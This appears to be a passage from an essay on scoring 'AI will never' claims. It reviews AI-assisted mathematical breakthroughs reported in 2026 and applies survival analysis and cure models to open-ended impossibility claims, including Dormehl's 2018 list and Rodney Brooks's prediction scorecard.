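Apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero lie in a vertical strip. Riemann conjectured that they lie exactly on its centre line. Their positions determine how far the number of primes below x can differ from a simple estimate. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, explain that until October mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a thin, narrowing sliver of the strip. Then an OpenAI model proved that there are none in the outer eighth on either side. They quote the mathematician Frank Calegari as saying that nobody had imagined anyone proving so much without proving the whole hypothesis.

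The whole Riemann hypothesis took six more weeks. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls a dinner at which somebody asked whether an AI proof was still several years off. He replied that one shouldn't be sure of such things any more. The next morning, 20 November, he woke to the news that Levent Alpöge had proved the hypothesis with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, and Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the mathematicians who verified it used several different proof-checking programs. Alpöge guided the search, but he says Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026). So the proof refutes the claim that "AI will never help to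 prove the Riemann hypothesis", but not the claim that AI will never prove it alone.

The local smoothing conjecture dates from 1991 and concerns how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published a proof by its models on 26 October 2026, together with a Lean version. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room one needs to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only the year before.

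The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture has the same logical form as the claims this report is about. It states that a certain kind of object, an exotic four-sphere, does not exist. The four-sphere is the four-dimensional counterpart of the ordinary sphere, which is a two-dimensional surface. Two spaces are topologically the same if their points can be matched one to one by a map that is continuous in both directions, and they are *smoothly* the same if some such map is also smooth in both directions. An exotic four-sphere would be topologically the same as the ordinary four-sphere but not smoothly the same.

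Michael Freedman settled the continuous version of the question in 1982, but for decades afterwards nobody could show that an exotic four-sphere existed. Several candidates turned out to be ordinary spheres. In six papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model gave examples of one, and a single example is enough to refute the conjecture.

The hard part was proving that a proposed example was one. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates why with the function y = x³. It is smooth and has a continuous inverse, but the inverse isn't smooth, since the cube root has a vertical tangent at zero. The two copies of the number line that it connects are still smoothly the same, because the map y = x and its inverse are both smooth. To show that a four-sphere is exotic, one must rule out every smooth map to the ordinary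 sphere that has a smooth inverse. This is an impossibility claim about infinitely many maps, so trying them one at a time could never confirm it. The proof instead uses an invariant, a quantity that must agree whenever two spaces are smoothly the same, so if it differs, no such map exists.

Lean has checked one of two routes to this result, which is enough to settle the conjecture itself. Morrison (2026), who helped develop the theory behind the other route, jokes in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that without a Lean proof "maybe it is nonsense" and has started a project to write one. The companion papers also argue, for instance, that there are infinitely many exotic four-spheres, but GeekRadar notes that the checked theorem doesn't cover this.

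At the old pace, the exponential model gives the Riemann hypothesis about a 0.5% chance of being solved in 2026, the local smoothing conjecture 1.8%, and the Poincaré question, counted from 1982, 1.6%. Multiplying these into one tiny probability would be unfair, because I picked the three problems after they had been solved. Mathematics has thousands of open problems, and a few old ones are solved every year. A fair test needs a list of problems drawn up before anyone knew which would be solved.

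### OpenAI's October run

In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade, at under $2,000 each. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) complained that OpenAI had not said how many other problems had cost as much without being solved. He was right to ask, because nobody can estimate a success rate without knowing the number of failures. OpenAI came close to providing that number on 6 October, when it posted 722 manuscripts covering 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given to an unreleased model.

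Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, then OpenAI's most expensive subscription, or its equivalent. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000. The two main exceptions, the result on the zeta function and a special case of the Hodge conjecture, took more.

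OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. By 10 October, 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the three withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Another 14 proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal at the frontier of mathematics.

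Suppose all 4,000 problems had been open for fifty years and would eventually be solved. Under the exponential model, about 56 would be solved in a year at the old pace. If they had been open for only ten years, the figure would be about 129. One AI model solved about 234 in a single run, with a few hours of computing for most of them. The comparison is crude, because I don't know the problems' real ages and OpenAI chose the problems, but it would take a very odd set of ages to make the run look like an ordinary year.

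Specialists also misjudged how soon particular problems would be solved. The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, implies that for many optimisation problems, assuming P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can give even a slightly better approximation than the standard method. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) lists his own predictions of when the conjecture would be proved. In 2006 he wrongly expected a proof by 2011, and in 2016 he correctly expected one by 2026. In January 2026 he was thinking it would take another ten to twenty years, but the proof was in the October release.

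That leaves over 3,600 problems on which the model made no reported progress. The failures confirm the bounded claim that this model did not solve these problems in this run. They are also good evidence that it cannot reliably solve a well-known open problem from one prompt, since it failed on more than 90% of them. But they show very little about any single remaining problem. If every problem had the average chance of a full solution, about 6%, one failure would multiply the odds of "never" by 1.06.

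A second run of the same model would add less than the first, because the first run already solved the problems that suited it. A different model or a much larger budget would be a better test. Within two months, OpenAI's models had also proved the local smoothing conjecture, found the lower bound for the matrix multiplication exponent, and refuted the smooth Poincaré conjecture. None of these results was in the October release.

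### P versus NP

One famous unsolved challenge is itself about an impossibility claim. In 1971, Stephen Cook asked whether two classes of problems, P and NP, are the same. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can *check* a proposed solution that quickly. For example, a completed large sudoku is easy to check, even though filling it in may take a very long search.

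Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which means that no fast algorithm exists for the hardest problems in NP, called NP-complete. A fast algorithm for one of these could be used to solve every other problem in NP quickly, by translating that problem into the NP-complete one. Finding such an algorithm, with a proof that it works, would refute the claim that none exists. Decades without one cannot confirm the claim, but a proof that no such algorithm is possible could, as with matrix multiplication.

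Scott Aaronson has argued that the long failure nevertheless strongly supports P ≠ NP. His argument, in a 2014 blog post on the scientific case for P ≠ NP, relies less on the number of years than on the pattern of results. Researchers have found fast algorithms for thousands of problems and proved thousands of others NP-complete. If P = NP, there is no real boundary between the two groups, and someone should by now have found a fast algorithm for a problem in the second. Instead, the fast algorithms often stop working at exactly the point where the NP-completeness proofs begin to apply.

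Some logical formulas are made of many clauses, each joining three different variables or their negations with "or", such as "A or B or not C". Setting every variable by a coin toss satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, since only one of the eight combinations fails, so satisfying 87.5% of the clauses is easy. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that a polynomial-time algorithm that guaranteed 88%, even for formulas where all the clauses can be satisfied together, would imply P = NP. People trying to design better algorithms and people trying to prove hardness had arrived at the same number, which is to be expected if P ≠ NP and looks like a strange coincidence otherwise. If the Unique Games Conjecture is true, there are many more such matches.

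There are good objections to this.

Each of the thousands of NP-complete problems can be translated into any other, so the failure to solve any of them quickly is in one sense a single failure. Aaronson can answer that people in different fields attacked their own versions with different methods, which makes the failure better evidence than one group's would be. But the problems still provide fewer independent tests than their number suggests.

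Donald Knuth, one of the founders of the analysis of algorithms, said in 2014 that he had come to believe P = NP, but that a proof would probably not reveal a usable algorithm. A polynomial-time algorithm can take n to the power of a trillion steps, and nobody would stumble on one like that while working on a practical problem such as scheduling exams. If Knuth is right, we would still see the same failures and the same fence, because the fence would separate simple fast algorithms from absurdly complicated ones. The fence is therefore strong evidence against a *practical* algorithm for NP-complete problems, but much weaker evidence for P ≠ NP over Knuth's version of P = NP. For the same reason, failures with present methods don't show whether something is impossible or just hasn't been done yet.

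Results from 2026 also give reason not to trust this kind of record too far. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) lists a new algorithm for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The algorithm needs slightly fewer than n log n steps, which no one had achieved since the 1960s. New algorithms also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, another claim based on a long failure to find faster methods. Still, these gains are small compared with what P = NP would require. The new Fourier transform replaces log n with about (log n)^0.9999999999999. Many researchers have also erred in the other direction, expecting matrix multiplication to be faster than it can be.

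Mathematicians can partly explain a second failure, the failure to *prove* P ≠ NP in fifty-five years. Taken alone, this failure would favour P = NP a little, because no such proof exists if P = NP. But in 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay imagined giving every computer an "oracle", a box that instantly answers questions of some fixed kind. They found one oracle with which P and NP become equal and another with which they differ. Any argument that would still work whatever oracle the computers had, including the diagonal argument behind the halting problem, therefore can't settle the question. Gasarch calls results like this barrier results. They show that years spent on those arguments had no chance of success, so those years should not count as exposure.

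P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, and two experts disagreed about how soon it would be solved. Researchers had considered Valiant's conjecture about the permanent a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. On 25 November, after the proofs of that conjecture, Aaronson wrote that he felt "in my bones", for the first time ever, that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Lance Fortnow, who writes the Computational Complexity blog with Gasarch, also believes that P ≠ NP but sees no good approach to proving it. In December he repeated an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine."

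Aaronson and Fortnow agree about which answer is right but disagree about h. The problem's age can't settle this, because it implies about a 1.3% chance for the next year only at the old pace, and both think the pace has changed. Aaronson is impressed that neighbouring problems, including the lower bound for matrix multiplication, were solved within days of each other. Fortnow argues that preliminary results are not the solution itself, which is a fair use of the argument about first steps. I lean towards Aaronson, because barriers to known methods do little to stop systems that have just found several new ones. But Fortnow's prediction is riskier because it has a deadline, whereas "not far" does not.

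### Records that can only rise

For some questions, even repeated successes do not settle the main claim. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. One solution is x = 3, y = 5. The tangent to the curve at that point meets the curve again at another solution in fractions, x = 129/100 and y = 383/1000, and repeating such steps gives infinitely many. The *rank* of a curve is the number of independent starting solutions needed to produce all the others in this way, leaving aside a finite number of special ones. This curve has rank 1.

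Mathematicians don't know whether there is a highest possible rank. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches using a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006 raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32, Quanta Magazine reported. Finding 32 independent solutions proves that the rank is at least 32, but ruling out a thirty-third requires a separate argument.

Each record refutes a claim of the form "no elliptic curve has a rank of r or more". No record helps confirm such a claim for a larger r, because there are infinitely many curves and a search covers finitely many. If the record stays at 32 for the next fifty years, 32 may be the maximum, or curves of rank 33 may have coefficients too large for the searches to reach.

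In a 2019 paper, Jennifer Park, Bjorn Poonen, John Voight and Melanie Matchett Wood used a statistical model to predict that only finitely many curves have a rank above 21. The new records are all above 21, but they don't refute the prediction, since any list of record curves is finite. To refute it, somebody would have to prove that infinitely many curves have a rank above 21.

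## How to count claims as held or failed

Sceptics about AI have a reputation for being wrong. The technology writer Luke Dormehl wrote in Digital Trends' *A.I. can do almost anything now* (2018) that for sixty years people had named tasks machines would never do, from playing chess to driving a car, and that machines had proved them wrong almost every time. To check whether this reputation is deserved, one has to list the claims and count how many have held and how many have failed. A simple tally with one column for each is misleading even if it is filled in without mistakes.

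### Why two columns mislead

An open-ended impossibility claim can fail on a particular date, but there is no date on which it has finally held. "No machine will beat the world chess champion in a match" failed in May 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov. The "held" column can therefore contain only claims that have not failed yet. On a fixed list, claims move from "held" to "failed" and not back, apart from mistakes such as the one about the ten Erdős problems, so the failed share can only rise. Its size on any given day depends partly on how long ago people made the claims.

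Suppose people make ten claims a year for thirty years about what AI can't do. All of the claims are false, and each year machines refute 1.7% of those still open. After thirty years, only 22% have failed. Counting the rest as held would give the sceptics a 78% success rate on claims that were all false. The rate would be even higher if most of the claims were recent, because machines would have had less time to refute them.

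### Censored claims and the survival curve

Medical statisticians often face this problem, for example when a study follows cancer patients until they relapse but ends while many of them are still well. If a patient joined four years before the end and is still well, the researchers know only that she went at least four years without a relapse. Statisticians call her case censored. A claim about AI is censored in the same way if nobody had refuted it when observation stopped. If the claim is open-ended, observation runs up to the present, so we know only that the claim has held so far.

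A survival curve, S(t), makes use of these cases without guessing how they end. For claims, S(t) is the share still standing t years after somebody made them. The standard way to estimate it, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, counts each case for only as long as somebody observed it. Take five claims:

- A failed after 4 years.
- B is 6 years old and still open.
- C failed after 10 years.
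- D is 15 years old and still open.
- E is 20 years old and still open.

All five claims reached year 4, when one failed, leaving 4/5. Only C, D and E reached year 10, when one of the three failed, leaving 2/3. The estimated share of claims that survive ten years is therefore 4/5 × 2/3, or about 53%. A simple tally would count three of the five, or 60%, as held, because it treats B as if it had already survived ten years.

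*Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis* (Maller, Resnick and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual version of the method, which assumes that the time when observation stops is unrelated to when the event would have happened. For claims, this means that recent ones must be as hard to refute as old ones, which is doubtful. Someone who makes a claim in 2026 chooses from the tasks that machines still can't do, which may be the harder ones, but the machines available to refute the claim are also much better from the first day.

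### Claims that will never fail

Everybody dies, so a survival curve for deaths eventually reaches zero. But some cancer patients never relapse, however long anyone follows them. In 1949 J. W. Boag proposed treating patients as a mixture of two groups, one permanently cured and the other still liable to die of the disease. Statisticians now call this a cure model, and it works for claims too:

S(t) = c + (1 − c)Su(t)

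Here c is the share of claims that will never fail, and Su(t) is the share of the others that have not failed by time t. Su(t) eventually falls to zero, so the share of all claims that have not failed falls to c. A claim may never fail because the task is impossible, or because nobody ever bothers to build a machine that can do it.

A censored claim may belong to either group, and we can't tell which from the claim itself. *Cure models in survival analysis* (Amico and Van Keilegom, 2017) illustrates this with 300 simulated patients. Observation stopped too early for 40% of them, and a fifth of those were not cured. We know that last figure only because the data were simulated.

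Suppose sceptics make 100 claims in the same year, and machines refute 40 of them within thirty years. At least three accounts of the other 60 fit that total:

| Account | Failed by year 30 | Failed by year 60 | Failed in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 claims are true, and all the false ones have fallen | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 30 claims are true, and the others fall at 2.8% a year | 40 | 57 | 70 |
| All 100 are false and fall at 1.7% a year | 40 | 64 | 100 |

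On the last account, 60% of the claims survive the first thirty years and 60% of those survive the next thirty, which leaves 36 of the original 100. A sceptic and an optimist could therefore agree on every refutation so far and still disagree about whether any of the claims is true. Waiting would help distinguish the accounts, but the two extreme ones would take another thirty years to differ by 24 claims.

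### When the curve goes flat

The dates of the refutations are more informative than the total. If all 40 came in the first fifteen years and none in the next fifteen, the survival curve drops to 60% and then plateaus. A steady rate that refuted 40 of 100 claims in the first half would have refuted about 24 of the remaining 60 in the second. Since no refutations came in the second half, it looks very unlikely that every claim is false and is refuted at a steady rate, and the natural estimate of c is 60%.

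But a plateau may end. When Maller and colleagues plotted Boag's data on 121 women with breast cancer, the curve was nearly level from about 90 months after diagnosis. It suggested that 30% were cured (95% confidence interval 19% to 48%). Yet one woman died of the disease at 120.6 months, so a doctor who had declared everybody cured at 90 months would have been wrong about her.

The height of a plateau can be taken as c only if the study has what statisticians call sufficient follow-up. Strictly, this means the study must last longer than the slowest uncured patient could take to relapse. Yuen and Musta (2024), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction*, note that hardly any study meets this condition, since a relapse after twenty years is rare but possible. They suggest stopping when an uncured patient would have only a small chance, such as 1%, of relapsing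 later. If false claims are refuted at a rate of 1.7% a year, meeting even this relaxed standard takes about 270 years. Because a study that stops too early overstates the cured share, they advise that, when in doubt, researchers assume follow-up is insufficient until the data show otherwise.

Amico and Van Keilegom discuss a study of 286 breast cancer patients in which the curve levelled off at around 60% and stayed there for more than seven years. They trust that plateau partly because there are strong medical reasons to think some patients are cured. A proof can provide that kind of reason for an impossibility claim, but most claims on a sceptic's list have no proof.

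Changing methods cause a worse problem. The model measures time from the day someone made the claim, but a new method puts every open claim at risk, whatever its age. Computer vision was a standard example of something hard for machines until deep learning sharply improved object recognition around 2012. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* notes that the main ideas dated from the 1980s and that researchers only later thought of running them on graphics chips. A plateau measured in 2010 would have reflected the limits of the methods then in use.

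The same thing happens on a smaller scale. Benjie Holson, who designed a set of challenges for humanoid robots, told Scientific American that he had expected the hardest to take a year or a year and a half. Robots completed almost all of them in three months. In the 100-claim example, if a new method raised the rate from 1.7% to 17% a year, about 51 of the 60 open claims would be refuted in the next ten years. The thirty years before the new method would count as follow-up only on the old ones, so follow-up on the new method would start at zero.

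### Five categories

A better tally sorts each claim into one of five categories according to its original wording, so that nobody can redefine the task after a success.

| Category | What puts a claim there | What could still move it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | A demonstration that others can check | A fault in the demonstration |
| Held to its deadline | The date has passed, and good records contain no success | A success that the records missed |
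| Proved | A proof that covers the machines and the task in the claim | A fault in the proof, or in the premises that link it to real systems |
| Still open | No demonstration, no proof and no deadline that has passed | A demonstration, a proof or a deadline |
| Too vague to score | Wording that leaves unclear what would count as a success | Nothing, since more precise wording makes a new claim |

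A completed test of a named system counts as a deadline that has passed. For open claims, the tally should also give their age and, if possible, how hard people have tried to refute them. It should exclude claims that no behaviour could refute, such as Searle's about understanding.

### Six things machines could not do in 2018

After noting how often sceptics had been wrong, Dormehl listed six things that machines still did badly. He wrote in the present tense and added that these were not "universal truths that can never change". As claims about the machines of 2018, they were mostly right. "No machine will ever do this" is a stronger claim than he made, but reading each item that way makes the list a useful exercise.

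Dormehl set a proper test for the first item, writing funny jokes. An AI has to write and perform a three-minute set, without stealing material, that makes half of an audience of non-programmers laugh. AI-written jokes were poor in 2018. A network trained on more than 43,000 jokes had produced one in which crossing a cow with a rhino gets you "A bungee with a dog." Today's chatbots do much better and might well pass, but apparently nobody has staged the test and published the result. The claim is therefore still open, and a single successful set would refute it.

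Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a coffee test, in which a robot must enter an unfamiliar American home, find the coffee machine, add water, find a mug and brew a cup. In 2025 a team in Edinburgh came close to part of this. The Engineer's *AI robot prepares coffee and adapts to real world challenges* describes a robot arm that searched for a mug in drawers with unfamiliar opening mechanisms, then made the coffee. But the robot was only an arm, so it couldn't walk into a home as Wozniak's test requires.

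In September 2026 the company Figure tested humanoid robots in 30 rented homes near San Francisco that the robots had never entered. The tasks were putting away 13 to 15 toys, making a bed and folding towels. Wallstreetcn's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* reports that the robots succeeded in 56% of attempts. Partial successes counted as failures, as did attempts in which a person had to step in for safety. Without its initial training on records of human behaviour, the same network succeeded in 9%. Figure had trained the robots on these three tasks in other places, so only the homes and the objects were new. The robots were not tested on making coffee, and the claim about that seems to be still open.

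Whether the coffee-test claim counts as held or failed could depend on which version of the test people use. Gunz (2026), in *The robot coffee test*, cites a median expert forecast of 2034 for a version with three unfamiliar homes and no mistakes. A robot that succeeded in 56% of homes would manage three in a row only about 18% of the time. The wider state of household robotics matters less, because a single checkable cup of coffee made in a stranger's kitchen would refute the claim. That would be true even though Epoch AI warns in *Where autonomy works* (2026) that a task can look solved in a demonstration and still go wrong in everyday use, and experts told CBS News that wide adoption of home robots would take years.

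The item on beating human sports teams is also open. Smith (2026), in *First 11 vs 11 humanoid soccer game played at RoboCup 2026*, reports the first match between two full teams of humanoid robots, from Bremen and Leipzig, but neither team faced human players. Dormehl asked whether robots would ever beat "a human soccer team" without saying how good the team had to be, so a win over a school team might be enough.

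The other three items are too vague to score:

- Writing good novels. Language models can already produce a book-length story, but Dormehl wanted one that "resonates with readers". A place on a bestseller list would be one test of that and a literary prize another, and a book could easily pass one and fail the other.
- Formulating creative strategies, as a great lawyer or chief executive does. Dormehl conceded that game-playing programs already devised strategies in 2018. AI has since found a new way to multiply matrices, which surely took creativity, but mathematicians can check a proof, whereas nobody can quickly check millions of legal arguments. The wording doesn't settle whether that difference matters.
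- Being human, which covers compassion, breaking the news of a fatal illness and coaching a top team. Whether patients would choose a machine to give them such news depends on the patients as well as the machine.

Of the six claims, three are therefore open and three are too vague. If the only categories were "held" and "failed", a sceptic could report that all six had held, while an optimist could count the claims about novels, strategies and jokes as failed and report three of each.

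### A scorecard that sceptics can win

The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a tally in which a sceptic can be right. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and he promised to review them every year until 2050. He marks each one as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic, and leaves the original wording alone. He uses three labels:

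- "NET 2028" (no earlier than) means that something will not happen before 2028.
- "BY 2028" means that it will happen by then.
- "NIML" (not in my lifetime) means that it will not happen before 2050.

The first and last claims are impossibility claims with a deadline, like Kapor's side of his bet with Kurzweil. They hold if the deadline passes before an AI does what was claimed to be impossible.

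In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judges that his predictions held up "pretty well", though overall he had been a little too optimistic about progress. He also tracks twenty forecasts about self-driving cars, mostly by executives. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none of them had come true, even late. Sceptics do much better in this record than in Dormehl's summary. One reason is that Dormehl was describing people who said "never", which can be refuted but not confirmed, while Brooks said "not before" a given date, which can be confirmed once the date passes.

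However, Brooks scores his own predictions, and one was awkward to score. He predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would offer arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He wrote that by the start of 2025 Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this". He did not count the prediction as a plain failure, because Waymo's staff can instruct the cars remotely and the cars have a more limited choice of drop-off points than a human driver. He has a separate category, "hemming and hawing", for achievements that look like the predicted one but fall short of what companies promised.

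That may be a fair correction, since "driverless" in 2018 suggested a car that needed no human help. But Brooks is less strict elsewhere. He also predicted that such services would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028, and he now counts services like Waymo's against that prediction. If he did the same for the 2032 prediction, it would hold only because of the limits on drop-off points.

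In the summer of 2026, Brooks published a new edition, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), which drops the long tables and settles seven predictions early, leaving 19. The prediction about 50 cities is one of the seven. Waymo had five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, and Brooks can't see how it could then grow from ten to 50 in a year. He is very probably right, but under the five categories the claim stays open until January 1, 2028, because settling claims early mixes the scorer's confidence with the results.

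In the same edition, Brooks complains that nobody had demonstrated a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its clutter and steps, and that the "homes" in company videos were film sets. Soon afterwards, Figure tested its robots in 30 real homes, and according to ifanr's *Figure 让机器人第一次「空手」进陌生人家* (2026), nobody operated them remotely. The trial answers part of his complaint, though the tasks didn't include climbing stairs. It doesn't refute his prediction that such a demonstration would come no earlier than 2026.

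### From past failures to the next claim

People often use records like these to argue that earlier claims failed, so the latest one will too. This argument relies on a failure rate, which depends on how one counts open claims. In the example of the 100 claims, leaving out the 60 open ones gives a failure rate of 40 out of 40, or 100%. Any list of open-ended claims would give the same result after its first refutation, unless somebody had proved one of the claims. Counting the open ones as held gives 40%, which is too low if any of them is false. The share that will eventually fail is therefore between 40% and 100%. If mathematicians had proved five of the claims, the upper limit would be 95%.

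Even a known rate would not apply equally to every claim. On the middle account in the example, 30 of the 100 claims are true, so a new claim of the same kind has a 70% chance of eventually failing. After thirty years, 60 claims are still standing and 30 of them are true, so each of the 60 has a 50% chance of eventually failing.

The earlier claims also have to be a fair sample, and the ones people remember seldom are. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that AI researchers mostly discuss tasks they find interesting, such as playing soccer, which is easy for people but hard for machines. They talk much less about picking hit songs or deciphering lost scripts, where there has been almost no progress. A list drawn from their discussions will therefore contain too many claims that were likely to fail. Dormehl adds that much of the progress in AI came in response to people who said a computer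 would never do something. If so, people try to refute famous claims more often than obscure ones.

Refutations aren't always separate pieces of evidence. If one new method, such as the language model, accounts for 25 of 40 refutations, those 25 show that one method worked very well, and the next claim may concern something it can't do.

Finally, the tally is only a guide to new claims that resemble the old ones. People already play chess, hold conversations and drive, so no law of nature forbids these things. That is a good reason to expect similar claims to fail, even without the tally, but it doesn't apply to tasks that nobody has ever done. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the record of 2.25 for the exponent of matrix multiplication can never be beaten. Every record from 1969 to October 2026 had eventually fallen, so anyone relying on that history would have expected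 2.25 to fall too.
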